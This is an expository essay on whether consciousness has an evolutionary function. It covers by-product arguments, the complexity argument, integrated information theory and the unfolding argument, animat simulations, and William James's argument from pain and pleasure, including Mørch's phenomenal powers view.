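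The weaker claim is easier to defend. Robinson and colleagues compare it with the claim that organisms on Earth cannot reproduce without DNA, although other life might use a different molecule. They say that retreating to the weaker claim has a drawback for adaptationists, because it makes experience one contingent trait among countless others. That may disappoint anyone who hoped that experience was indispensable to intelligence, but experience could still be an adaptation, just as a swallow's feathers are an adaptation even though bats fly without them.

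Robinson and colleagues accept that the weaker claim gives experience a function. They add that if creatures could have evolved the same abilities without experience, we might as well consider whether experience is superfluous. Their point is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it does not count against the weaker claim.

They also argue that what happens inside an organism makes no difference to selection. If two animals search for food in exactly the same way, it does not matter that their brains compute the strategy differently. They concede in a footnote that it would matter if one computation used more energy. This exception is important because selection could favour experience if it lets a brain do the same work faster or with less wiring, as Lacalli suggested, even though an unconscious brain could produce the same behaviour.

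Adaptationists would still need evidence that experience makes such a difference in humans. Robinson and colleagues consider possible evidence from patients who can manage only routine behaviour during complex partial seizures, but they argue that the seizures may impair consciousness and planning separately.

### Rosenthal's account of conscious thought

Robinson and colleagues leave open what experience is a by-product of, but Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, gives a detailed answer for thoughts and desires. He distinguishes what a mental state does from what its being conscious adds. For example, a desire for water makes a person look for something to drink, but he thinks that being conscious makes the desire little or no more useful.

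Rosenthal's main reason is that thinking is rational when thoughts lead to one another in ways that fit their content. For example, the thought that it is raining, together with a desire to stay dry, leads someone to take an umbrella. He says thoughts and desires have their content and these connections whether or not they are conscious.

People work out sums better consciously, which seems to suggest that consciousness helps. Rosenthal replies that they learned the rules of arithmetic by putting them into words, so they also apply them best in words. He adds that, in people, any thought expressed in words is conscious. Using words would then explain both why people do the sum well and why their thinking is conscious.

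Rosenthal's explanation of how thoughts became conscious begins with people who could talk but were not yet conscious of their own thoughts. They came to explain what others said and did by supposing that thoughts and desires lay behind it, which helped them deal with one another. They then applied the same theory to themselves, working out what they thought from their own words and actions. With practice the inference became so automatic that they no longer noticed making it, and they seemed to be aware of their thoughts directly. On Rosenthal's higher-order theory, this kind of awareness is what makes a thought conscious. Applying the theory to others and to oneself was useful, but the feeling of directness added no further benefit.

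Rosenthal denies that this makes him an epiphenomenalist. He thinks the consciousness of thoughts may have effects, but that any effects are "too small, varied, or neutral" to have benefited people consistently.

This account does not extend easily to pain or the taste of coffee. Rosenthal accepts that animals without language often have conscious perceptions, so he needs a different explanation for those. In the abstract of a later talk, *Does Consciousness Have any Utility?* (2012), he says similar considerations apply to perceiving, sensing and feeling, but he again concentrates on thoughts and desires.

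Rosenthal's approach also assumes that a sensation can occur without being conscious, so we can ask what consciousness adds to it. In the online discussion of his talk, Harnad objected that an unfelt feeling is a contradiction. Rosenthal answered that they were mostly using words differently, and that states we are unaware of can have the same qualities as conscious ones. Someone who agrees with Harnad could still accept that conscious thought is a by-product, but would need another argument to show that pain is one too.

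### Complexity as evidence of adaptation

The best argument against the by-product view is that experience is too complex to be anything but an adaptation. Nichols and Grantham (2000) make this argument in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, and it does not depend on knowing what experience is for.

Biologists often identify adaptations by comparing species. Chimpanzees, for example, have much larger testes than gorillas or orangutans. Female chimpanzees often mate with several males, so a male that produces more sperm has an advantage, and other primates with similar mating systems also have large testes. This method requires related species that differ in the trait. Nobody has a reliable test for which animals have experience, and if all vertebrates have it, there may be no closely related species without it.

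Nichols and Grantham argue instead from complexity. An eye has many parts that work together to produce vision, and they are very unlikely to have come together by chance. But we can see how well the parts fit together only because we know that eyes are for seeing. If Nichols and Grantham assumed that experience was for something, an epiphenomenalist could fairly accuse them of begging the question.

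Biologists judged some organs to be adaptations before anyone knew their function. Fish have a lateral line, a system of small sense organs that sit in channels along the body and connect to a nerve. Sharks have clusters of organs in the head called the ampullae of Lorenzini. Biologists later discovered that the lateral line detects water currents and pressure waves, and that the ampullae help sharks find prey buried in mud. The biologist John Maynard Smith remarked that while the function of the ampullae was still unknown, nobody considered the possibility that they had none.

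This inference is reasonable because complex structures take energy to build and maintain, so they tend to deteriorate when they stop being useful. For example, one group of hagfish, which burrows in soft mud where little water flows past the skin, has lost the lateral line completely. Another group, which may spend less time in burrows, sometimes has a remnant of it.

Nichols and Grantham think experience has a similar structure, with many separate channels leading into a single system. The single system is the unity of experience, as when someone has a toothache while seeing a couch and some roses, all as parts of one conscious state. The evidence for separate channels comes from patients who have lost one kind of experience and kept the rest. People with blindsight, for instance, still hear and feel normally. In a similar condition affecting touch, a patient says she feels nothing on her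 hand but can guess accurately about what is touching it. Some people with achromatopsia say they see only in black and white but can still tell some colours apart.

In each case, the information reaches the brain but does not become part of the patient's experience. Nichols and Grantham infer that damage has blocked one of several channels, each of which must use energy. They asked a number of biologists about a system with this structure, and all said they would expect it to be an adaptation.

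Robinson and colleagues reply that the complexity may belong to unconscious processing. The brain might combine information from the senses without any experience, and the unified experience might come afterwards as a by-product. They point out that breathing and blinking depend on complex systems that usually work without our awareness.

Nichols and Grantham anticipated a version of this objection, in which experience only seems complex because access consciousness is complex. They answer that critics would have to show that a separate system provides access. Otherwise, the system that produces experience also makes information available for reasoning and action, and selection shaped it for that purpose. This would be true even if something else could have done the job, just as thumbs are for grasping even though people who lose the use of their hands can learn to grasp with their toes.

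Robinson and colleagues respond that if experience is a by-product, one system rather than two could perform all the useful functions and also produce experience, much as haemoglobin carries oxygen and also makes blood red.

This reply succeeds against the argument as Nichols and Grantham present it. Their evidence about channels comes from what patients can and cannot report, so it shows most directly that the routes by which information becomes available for report are complex. That complexity is good evidence that selection shaped those routes, but it is evidence that selection shaped experience only if experience is part of the system rather than something the system produces. There is also no equivalent of the hagfish, since we know of no animal that has lost experience while keeping the processing that normally goes with it, or the reverse. But Nichols and Grantham are right that the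 mere possibility that experience is a by-product proves little. If experience is a separate product of the system, their critics should be able to say how the system produces it.

### Evidence for by-product claims

Many people find it hard to believe that something as important as experience could be a by-product. The most striking features of animals, such as the elephant's trunk, are usually adaptations. Robinson and colleagues answer that what matters to us need not have mattered in evolution. Sex matters in both ways, but watching films probably matters only to us. They also speculate that our sense that experience is important may be a side effect of having it.

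Mikhalevich thinks that the study of consciousness still shows traces of adaptationism, which she describes as the idea that selection is the main cause of evolutionary change and that only adaptive explanations really explain anything. Philosophers distinguish three versions of it:

- Empirical adaptationism is a claim about how powerful selection has been.
- Explanatory adaptationism says that explaining adaptations is the central goal of evolutionary biology.
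- Methodological adaptationism recommends looking for adaptive explanations as the best way to understand traits.

The methodological version is close to the heuristic form of the function demand, and Mikhalevich leaves open whether researchers should adopt it. But she thinks they should ask how consciousness evolved rather than what its adaptive function is, because the second question assumes it has one. In *What if Consciousness has no Function?* (2023), a commentary on unlimited associative learning, Belardinelli and Pievani also dispute the assumption that consciousness needs a function.

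Mikhalevich also expects defenders of the by-product view to provide evidence. She draws on the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who argued that the female orgasm is an evolutionary by-product and faced the objection that this meant giving up on explaining it. Lloyd replied that a by-product explanation is a substantial claim that requires evidence about how development links the by-product to a trait that selection favoured. Mikhalevich adds that such an explanation may be harder to establish than an adaptive one, because it has to explain both the link and why the other trait was useful. Nobody has yet described such a link for experience in any detail.

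By-product explanations may also seem too dependent on accidents of history to predict where else experience occurs. Mikhalevich says that if this were true of all of them, it could be reasonable to keep looking for a function. But if experience came with every sufficiently powerful information processor, as Robinson and colleagues suggest it might, researchers could predict where to find it by measuring processing power, even if it had no function.

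Mikhalevich accepts that a trait which is complex and takes a lot of resources to maintain is probably an adaptation, even if nobody knows what it does. But she argues that we have no independent evidence that experience is complex or takes a lot of resources. It may seem complex to us partly because we value it so highly. A brain certainly uses a lot of energy, but to show that experience does too, researchers would have to find out how much of that energy goes into producing it, beyond the processing that the animal needs anyway.

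## Theories that explain experience without giving it a function

Some researchers think a theory of consciousness only has to explain how brains produce experience. Even if biologists agreed on whether experience is an adaptation or a by-product, they would still not know how brains produce it. These researchers accept that evolutionary biology can reasonably ask what experience is good for, but they think a theory of consciousness can be complete without an answer.

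### What an explanation of every function leaves out

The usual starting point for this view is Chalmers's hard problem. His argument depends on how scientists explain things by their functions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the gene:

1. The gene is the unit of hereditary transmission.
2. Regions of DNA are the unit of hereditary transmission.
3. Therefore, genes are regions of DNA.

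The first step comes from analysing what "gene" means, and the second is a discovery. Chalmers thinks there can be no similar first step for experience, because no description of what a state does captures what we mean when we say it feels like something. He concludes that discoveries about the brain leave the hard problem unsolved.

Chalmers tests this on particular theories. Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that experience depends on rhythmic activity in the cortex, at 35 to 75 cycles per second. An object's colour and shape are processed in separate pathways, and the rhythm might explain how the brain binds the two together. But Chalmers says we would still not know why binding should come with experience. He makes the same objection to global workspace theory.

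People once thought that life, too, was beyond physical explanation. Chalmers replies that the vitalists, who believed in a special life force, doubted that physical mechanisms could perform functions such as reproduction, and biochemists removed that doubt by finding the mechanisms. He already accepts that physical mechanisms perform all the brain's functions, so finding them would not answer his question.

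A functionalist can deny that there is any further question. If someone asks why widely available information is conscious, a workspace theorist can answer that being conscious means being widely available. Chalmers and many others find that answer unsatisfactory, but Chalmers's argument has little force for anyone who accepts it.

If Chalmers is right, an account of functions is not enough to explain experience, but a theory of consciousness may still need one. The functions he discusses are also mostly abilities that experience accompanies, such as telling colours apart and reporting what one sees. Explaining all of these could leave the hard problem unsolved even if experience itself did something useful.

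Chalmers's own proposal gives a better reason to leave function out, because it treats experience as a fundamental feature of the world, like mass or electric charge. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, so James Clerk Maxwell and others added new basic properties and laws. Chalmers would similarly add laws relating physical processes to the experiences they give rise to. These laws would not explain why experience exists at all, but physics does not explain why matter exists either.

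David Chalmers expects a theory that treats experience as fundamental to have a few simple laws, like physics, rather than the complexity of biology. Nobody considers a theory of mass incomplete because it doesn't say what mass is for. The new laws would leave the existing laws of physics unchanged, so it is hard to see what effect experience could have. Other forms of property dualism share this difficulty.

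However, a property can be fundamental and still raise evolutionary questions. Mass is fundamental, but biologists can ask why elephants have so much of it. If we could use Chalmers's laws to work out which brains have experience, biologists could ask why animals evolved brains of that kind, and whether the experience helped them.

### Experience as integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, leaves function out in a different way. Tononi started from general features of experience, such as its unity, and asked what a physical system must be like to have them. His answer is about the system's causal structure, or how its parts affect one another, rather than what the system does in the outside world.

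The theory's central quantity is Φ (pronounced "phi"), which measures how far a system is more than a collection of separate parts. *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory* (Ruan and Li, 2024) describes the main idea behind the calculation, whose details have changed with each version of the theory. A theorist works out how probable the system's present state makes each possible past and future state, then cuts the causal links between some parts and others and measures how much those probabilities change. Φ is the smallest change that any such cut produces. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system does not count as a single thing.

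Φ is always zero in a feedforward network, where signals travel in only one direction. Only recurrent networks, which have feedback between their parts, can have a Φ above zero. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has mostly feedforward circuits, which fits evidence that it plays no particular part in producing human experience. Researchers have also found that a practical stand-in for Φ is high when people are awake and low when they are in deep sleep or a coma.

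Supporters of IIT hold that experience is integrated causal structure, not just correlated with it. Any system with the right structure therefore has experience, however little it can do. Critics object that even something as simple as a diode might then be conscious. If IIT is right, two systems could also behave identically even though only one of them feels anything.

### The unfolding argument

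Two simple alarms show how this could happen. Each has a light sensor and a lamp that should come on after the first flash of light and stay on. Signals take one time step to pass between units, and a unit turns off after one step unless something turns it on again.

The loop alarm has two units, A and B. A flash switches on A, which switches on B, which switches A on again, and so on. The lamp is lit whenever either unit is on, so it stays lit while the signal goes back and forth. The chain alarm has four units in a row. A flash switches on the first, and each unit switches on the next until the signal reaches the end. Its lamp is lit whenever any of the four is on.

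The two alarms respond identically to every possible sequence of flashes in a five-step test. But A and B affect each other, so the loop's Φ is above zero, while no unit in the chain affects an earlier one, so the chain's Φ is zero. According to IIT, the loop therefore has at least a trace of experience and the chain has none.

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) applies this reasoning to whole brains. Mathematicians have proved that feedforward and recurrent networks can each approximate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as one likes. In principle, an engineer could "unfold" any recurrent network into a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Researchers have built networks of both kinds that play Atari video games better than people do.

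Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same signals as the original tissue, so the rest of her brain works as before. She still says she enjoys the sound of rain, and she gives the same answers in every hearing experiment.

If supporters of IIT allow that she still hears the rain, experience does not require the causal structure they say it does, and their theory is false. If they insist that she no longer hears it, no experiment on what she says or does could support them. Doerig and colleagues argue that supporters also cannot appeal to the difference inside her head, because they are still trying to find out which brain processes produce experience, and conclude that IIT is either false or unscientific.

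An engineer could also do the reverse, by inserting a recurrent device with a high Φ into a feedforward network and adding feedforward units after it to cancel its effect on the output. The network's reports would stay the same, but IIT would imply that the network had a rich experience. Depending on the device, the network might report seeing a cat while IIT implied that it was smelling ham.

Doerig and colleagues want scientists to describe consciousness "in terms of what it does, and not how it does it". But even if their argument succeeded, it would not show that a theory has to say how experience benefits an animal, and the same is true of Cohen and Dennett's perfect experiment.

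Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) reply in *When philosophical nuance matters* that the argument would rule out far too much. Many different procedures can produce the same behaviour. For example, a program can add seven to a number and subtract seven again before it starts a calculation, without changing the answer. Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that behaves like an intelligent person in conversation but does no reasoning, because it looks up every reply in an enormous table.

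If inputs and outputs were the only evidence allowed, nobody could tell whether a person's answers came from a global workspace or from such a table. Global workspace theory would be as unscientific as IIT, although Doerig and colleagues think it avoids this problem. They reply that a table that did the same job would also count as a workspace. Usher and colleagues object that this makes consciousness a matter of behaviour alone, whereas functionalists care about the processes that produce the behaviour. Their objection is good and suggests that the rule about evidence is too strict.

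Usher and colleagues would also allow evidence from the brain and from our own experience. When someone who is awake and paying attention looks at a clearly visible object, we can infer without asking her that she sees it, because we know that we would. They propose testing whether human experience requires feedback. Researchers could use magnetic stimulation to disrupt feedback in one area of the brain, then ask volunteers whether their experience changes, or try it on themselves.

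This test does not assume that IIT is true, but it would not isolate what is distinctive about the theory. Disrupting the feedback would probably also change what that area of the brain does. A change in experience would therefore fit both a theory on which feedback matters in itself and one on which it matters because of what it does. To separate the two, researchers would have to replace the feedback with feedforward circuits that did the same thing, but then nobody's reports would change. Usher and colleagues accept that a theory covering robots with such circuits would need further argument. For now, they recommend testing theories only on humans.

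Herzog, Schurger and Doerig later added, in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022), that IIT makes experience epiphenomenal. But the fact that another structure could have produced the same behaviour does not show that experience has no effects. A match can cause a fire even if a lighter would have done equally well, and in the loop alarm, A and B keep the lamp on. If experience is their causal structure, it is involved in what they do. Herzog and colleagues have a stronger point about reports. If a system could describe a cat while smelling ham, supporters of IIT need some reason to trust the reports of experience on which they base their theory.

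### Why evolution might favour integration

Natural selection could not favor the loop alarm over the chain alarm based on how their lamps behave, but *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* acknowledges that it could favor whichever uses fewer resources. In a test of a hundred steps, the chain would need 99 units and the loop would still need only two. Supporters of IIT similarly say that integrated brains evolved because they can do more with the same number of parts.

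Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, tested the idea on simulated creatures called animats. Each animat had a brain of eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements that could connect them. It played a game similar to Tetris, moving left or right to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and the sensors had a gap between them, so an animat often had to remember what it had sensed a moment earlier.

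Albantakis and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each of four tasks, of which Task 1 needed the least memory and Task 4 the most. Each simulation ran for 60,000 generations, starting with 100 animats whose brains had no connections. Each animat faced 128 falling blocks, and those that handled more of them correctly were more likely to leave descendants, whose genes mutated at random. The researchers calculated Φ along one line of descent in each simulation.

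| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Best score with Φ = 0 | Average correlation between Φ and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 100% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 96% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 90% | 0.50 |

Integration made little difference in Task 1. Animats reached a perfect score in 13 simulations, and in seven of these their brains had no integration (Φ = 0). In one case, the score jumped just as the brain lost integration. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect scorers had integrated brains. No simulation of Task 4 ended with a perfect score, but the animats had integrated brains in all eight that ended above 90%.

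Albantakis and colleagues also repeated Task 1 with one sensor disabled, which forced the animats to rely more on memory although the blocks were the same. These animats evolved a higher average Φ than those with two working sensors. This is evidence that the need for memory, rather than something else about the harder tasks, favoured integration.

Integrated brains may also adapt better. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) started with animats that already had perfect scores, some with integrated brains and some without, and then added blocks of new sizes. When the new blocks fitted the old rules, the integrated animats' scores fell less, recovered faster, and were still higher 30,000 generations later.

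These results show that selection can favour integration when a brain has few parts and a task needs memory. The limit on parts is essential because, as Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge, a brain with a Φ of zero could do any of the tasks if it had enough elements and time. Doerig and colleagues also point out that feedforward networks can recognise images more efficiently than integrated ones. Real brains have far more than four hidden elements, but they also face much harder tasks and have to fit inside a skull, so it is plausible that selection favours integration in them too.

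The implications for experience depend on whether IIT is true. If experience is integrated structure, selection for that structure was selection for experience, and the function of experience would be to let a small brain do more. That would partly answer Newen and Montemayor's complaint that the theory has no connection with evolution. Doerig and colleagues think integration merely tends to accompany experience in humans, because both accompany efficient processing. We can't use the simulations to decide between these views, because nobody knows whether an animat feels anything.

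Supporters of IIT define experience without mentioning any benefit, and then research separately what benefit it might have. The theory therefore does not imply that experience is useless.

### The redness of blood

The redness of blood is a good test of whether a theory can leave function out. BBVA OpenMind's *Evolution's Useless Traits* treats it as a by-product of haemoglobin's structure. Mind Matters (2020) quotes the biologist Jerry Coyne using the same example to argue that consciousness could be a by-product too, against a philosopher who had argued that consciousness could not have evolved by natural selection.

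Chemists can explain why blood is red by describing which light haemoglobin absorbs and reflects. If biologists discovered that the redness was useful, perhaps because a flushed face sends a signal to other people, the chemical explanation would still hold. This counts against the strong form of the demand that a theory say what something is for, at least as a general rule about explanation.

Function does partly explain why humans have red blood rather than blood of another colour, because blood needs something to carry oxygen and our ancestors evolved haemoglobin to do it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Icefish Study Adds Another Color to the Story of Blood* (2019), crustaceans and octopuses instead use a bluish pigment that contains copper, and some worms use a greenish one. Since blood of several colours can carry oxygen, we have good reason to think that redness is not what makes haemoglobin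 useful, but nobody has comparable evidence about experience.

The example of blood shows that a theory of consciousness could succeed without mentioning function, but not that Chalmers's theory or IIT has succeeded. Once we know how haemoglobin absorbs light, we can work out that blood will look red to people with normal sight in daylight. Chalmers argues that nothing we know about the brain lets us work out that it will have experience. His proposed laws would connect the brain to experience without explaining the connection further, and IIT assumes an identity that its critics dispute.

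Experience may be defined by what it does, as a gene is defined by its role in heredity. Or it may be like the redness of blood, which we can describe without mentioning anything blood does for the body. If functionalists are right, experience is like a gene, and a theory that leaves out its causal role leaves out experience itself. Even then, the theory would not have to say why natural selection favoured that role, just as a biologist can explain how DNA transmits traits without explaining how heredity first evolved.

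## The argument from pain and pleasure

T. H. Huxley held that feelings have no physical effects, and he compared experience to a locomotive's steam whistle, which doesn't help the engine run. The comparison is imperfect, since a real whistle uses up steam and makes people step off the track. *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (Klein, 2019) recounts that physiologists had explained reflexes as purely mechanical processes, and that Huxley and others hoped to explain voluntary action in the same way.

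Many people reject epiphenomenalism because they find it obvious that pain makes us act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epiphenomenalists reply that it can never be obvious what causes what. In an animated cartoon, one character seems to knock another over, although neither drawing affects the other. Anyone who thinks that feelings affect behaviour therefore needs evidence, and the psychologist William James thought that evolution supplied some.

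### James's argument and Popper's

James observed that starvation, suffocation, burns and poisoning are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Natural selection can explain this if feelings affect behaviour. In his example, an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within four or five minutes, while animals that hated suffocating would survive and have offspring like themselves. But if feelings had no effect on behaviour, he saw no reason why burns should not "give thrills of delight". Its nerves would still make the burnt animal pull away, and it would survive as well as any other.

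James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk. He thought they all concerned experiences that are either not vital or not universal.

The philosopher Karl Popper later used evolution against Huxley in a simpler way. Hedda Hassel Mørch (2017) sets out his argument in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*:

1. Experience evolved.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, experience is useless.
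3. Useless features do not evolve.
4. Therefore epiphenomenalism is false.

The third step is wrong because useless features can evolve as by-products. C. D. Broad anticipated this problem in 1925, and Frank Jackson pointed it out in 1982.

By-products are less of a problem for James, because he did not need to claim that useless features never evolve. He was looking for the best explanation of why pains and pleasures match harms and benefits so well, and that match would be surprising if these feelings were useless by-products. A by-product such as the blind spot in the eye does not look as though it has a purpose.

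Klein points out that James explained the extreme fear of heights as a by-product, because it varies greatly between people and does more harm than good. The pains and pleasures that go with vital needs vary less. Nearly everyone finds a broken leg worse than a pulled hair, and the more dangerous injury usually hurts more. The feelings also differ with the need, so a dehydrated person wants water and someone short of sodium craves salt. Like Nichols and Grantham, Klein treats complexity as a sign of selection, and he also counts how precisely the feelings match the harms as one.

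One reply is that natural selection may have shaped only the brain's signals. A brain needs stronger signals for worse injuries, so that the animal attends to a broken leg before a torn nail. If a law of nature makes pain increase with the strength of the injury signal, pains will be graded too, even if they have no effects. This reply does not explain why the strongest signal feels agonising rather than delightful.

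### Six ways to pair feelings with behaviour

James's own explanation has the same gap. An animal that enjoys suffocating will drown only if enjoyment makes it seek more of the same. If pleasure made animals back away and pain drew them closer, an animal that enjoyed suffocating would keep its head above water, and selection would have favoured it. Selection can link harm to whichever feeling causes avoidance, but if a law of nature already determines which feeling that is, selection cannot make it pain.

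Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* makes the same point about "pain-pleasure inverts", imaginary creatures that behave as we do but feel pleasure where we feel pain, and pain where we feel pleasure. They would pass on their genes just as well as we do, so evolutionary explanations of our feelings already assume that we are not like them. For example, Cabanac's proposal that animals choose by comparing pleasures assumes that pleasure attracts.

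The philosophers William Robinson and Joseph Corabi have used this gap to argue that physicalism and interactionism explain the match no better than epiphenomenalism does. To see why, suppose there are three kinds of feeling, which are pain, pleasure and a neutral one, and two roles a feeling can go with, which are avoiding things and pursuing them. If each role has a different feeling, any of the three can go with avoidance and either of the remaining two with pursuit, which makes six possible pairings.

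| Feeling that goes with avoidance | Feeling that goes with pursuit | What a burn and a meal would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Pleasure | The burn hurts and the meal is enjoyable (the actual pairing) |
| Pain | Neutral | The burn hurts and the meal is neither pleasant nor unpleasant |
| Pleasure | Pain | The burn is enjoyable and the meal hurts |
| Pleasure | Neutral | The burn is enjoyable and the meal is neither pleasant nor unpleasant |
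| Neutral | Pain | The burn is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and the meal hurts |
| Neutral | Pleasure | The burn is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and the meal is enjoyable |

An animal with any of these pairings would flee from fire and eat when hungry. The three views differ on whether the feeling is a side effect of the brain state behind the behaviour, a further cause of the behaviour or the brain state itself, but none of them predicts which feeling the animal will have. If all six pairings are equally likely before we look, the actual one has a probability of 1/6 on each view.

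Evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable on one than on the other. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the old odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. The evidence from pain and pleasure has a probability of 1/6 on both physicalism and epiphenomenalism, so the ratio is 1. Someone who thought physicalism nine times as likely as epiphenomenalism before considering this evidence should think the same afterwards.

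A physicalist could hold more specifically that pain is the state that causes avoidance and pleasure is the state that causes pursuit. The actual pairing would then have a probability of 1. But this view is one of six equally likely versions of physicalism, so it starts with only a sixth of physicalism's probability, which cancels out the gain. An epiphenomenalist can do the same by specifying that the brain state that causes avoidance also produces pain.

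The 1/6 figure depends on the simple set-up, but the objection doesn't. A defender of James's argument would have to show that the actual pairing is more likely if feelings have effects than if they have none.

Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, uses a much smaller probability to show how much the match needs explaining. He lists thirteen situations, such as touching a hotplate, facing rejection and eating a rich meal. If each was equally likely to feel pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance that all thirteen would feel as they should is 1 in 3¹³, or 1 in 1,594,323. Zietsch calls this a crude illustration, and it assumes that each situation acquired its feeling independently. If a single law connects bad feelings with avoidance, the thirteen matches are one coincidence, and the odds are closer to those in the table.

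A one-in-six result is not very remarkable, but Mørch argues that it still deserves an explanation, because some other pairing was more likely than not. We also can't explain it by saying that otherwise we wouldn't be here to ask, since creatures with the other pairings would be alive and conscious too.

### What physicalists can reply

Physicalists can object that if pain is a certain brain state, it could not have been any other state, just as water could not have been anything but H₂O. The probability of the actual pairing would then be 1. Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, replies that nobody can know such an identity before neuroscientists investigate. Until then, it is intelligible that the state that causes avoidance might turn out to be pleasure, and the probabilities in the example measure what we should expect before we know. Mørch adds that if necessity were enough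 to explain the pairing, we could "explain" every event in history by supposing that everything happens necessarily.

Some functionalists have a better answer. If "pain" means the state that injuries cause and that makes a creature try to get away, then nobody could feel pleasure in that role, and five of the six pairings are contradictions. Mørch accepts that this view, called analytic functionalism, would make the match almost certain. She thinks it would also remove the puzzle, so its supporters should defend it by analysing the concept of pain, not by appealing to evolution. Most physicalists now reject analytic functionalism. According to Zietsch, William Robinson has suggested a similar defence of epiphenomenalism, that "pleasure" refers to whatever feeling the brain's reward system produces.

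In *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, Corabi (2014) concludes that James's argument fails completely. He also thinks that James should have used the most specific evidence available, such as the fact that a particular kind of cut causes a particular kind of pain. William Robinson disagrees, arguing that these details leave out what needs explaining, namely that harmful things in general feel bad. He adds that physicalism by itself is compatible with arsenic being delicious. Robinson doubts that James's argument favours physicalism, but still calls it "formidable" because epiphenomenalists must respond to it. They can offer their own explanation of why harmful things feel bad or, as Robinson does here, argue that their rivals have none.

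In *Quanta and Qualia*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2016) uses James's reasoning to conclude that experience must have physical effects. But he also raises the problem that any equations for those effects might work equally well if we relabelled painful states as pleasurable, and says he has no plausible solution. Unless someone finds one, the match between feelings and fitness gives us no reason to prefer ordinary physicalism or interactionism to Huxley's view.

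### Phenomenal powers

Mørch agrees that the standard views fail and proposes another, the phenomenal powers view, on which feelings produce their effects because of how they feel. She holds that a creature tries to avoid pain simply because it feels bad and is drawn to pleasure simply because it feels good, so no further law has to connect the feeling with the effect. Other motives can interfere, as when someone puts up with the sting of cleaning a wound to prevent worse pain later.

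To support this, Mørch imagines a woman called Maya who was born unable to feel pain and has grown up too isolated to learn how people react to it. Doctors cure her, and she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could predict from this one experience alone that anyone who felt the same thing would try to avoid it. Physical properties are different, since nobody could work out how fast heavy objects fall from how it feels to hold one.

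If Mørch is right, pain could not have been paired with pursuit, or pleasure with avoidance. In the example, the actual pairing has a probability of 1 on her view and 1/6 on the others. Someone who initially thought her view had a 10% chance of being true should raise this to 40%, because 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15, and 0.1 is 40% of the total. Someone who started at 2% would reach only about 11%. Her view ends up more likely than not only if its initial probability is above 1/7.

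Mørch denies that she has simply chosen an assumption that gives the right answer, like the physicalist who specifies the correct pairing. She answers that her view is a single general principle, that feelings act because of how they feel, which does not mention avoidance or pursuit. The prediction comes from combining this principle with how pain and pleasure feel, which everyone already knows. This is a good answer, but it depends on whether we can tell from the feel of pain what it must do. If we can't, the principle doesn't favour any of the six pairings, and the probability falls back to 1/6.

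Zietsch thinks the example of Maya cannot show this. The nail in her foot makes us think of injury as well as pain, and we have all spent our lives associating the two. We keep that association even when we are told that Maya has none. Mørch replies that an ordinary association would not make the alternatives inconceivable. For example, people find it odd that objects could affect each other at a distance, but they can imagine it.

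Zietsch says he can imagine liking pain, and often does like it. He bites the inside of his cheek because he enjoys the sensation, and stops enjoying it only when he is about to damage the tissue. Mørch could say that a liked sensation is not pain in her sense, because she means pain with its usual unpleasant quality. Zietsch objects that if pain is by definition something we dislike and avoid, her view is true but explains nothing. Mørch tries to avoid this problem by defining pain by how it feels, not by what it makes people do. The disagreement is then about whether Zietsch has that feeling when he bites his cheek, and it is hard to see how anyone else could settle it.

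His other objections are that pain can lead to countless actions, such as turning off a tap or taking a painkiller, and that a scientist could in principle rewire a brain so that pain led to something other than avoidance. The first is weak, because Mørch claims only that pain makes creatures try to avoid it, and they can try in different ways. The second is more serious. Pain and attempts to escape it depend on different parts of the brain, and Mørch has to say, as Zietsch reports she does, that no rewiring could separate them while the pain stayed the same.

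Another problem is explaining how trying leads to moving. Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, accept that it is hard to imagine pain without a wish to be rid of it. But they find it easy to imagine pain having different physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch admits that her view may predict only what creatures try to do, and suggests that selection would favour those whose attempts succeed. But an animal that felt pain at every meal, and always tried and failed to stop eating, would still survive. Selection would rule it out only if the connection between trying and moving depended on inherited wiring and not on a fixed law. Without some such assumption, Mørch's view does not make the actual pairing certain.

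The phenomenal powers view therefore does better than the standard ones only if we accept a strong claim about what feelings must do. The example of Maya gives those who find it convincing an argument that experience has effects, but for anyone else the objections to James still stand. Mørch also notes that her view may conflict with physicalism, because physics does not seem to reveal any quality whose effects we could predict in this way.

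### Learning that pain is bad

Zietsch suggests that each of us learned to find pain unpleasant, and that neither selection nor a special power made it so. Animals that associate a red light with an electric shock come to avoid the light, and people come to dislike things they have experienced together with something bad. In Zietsch's account, which he calls sensational associative learning, we come to dislike the sensation of pain in the same way.

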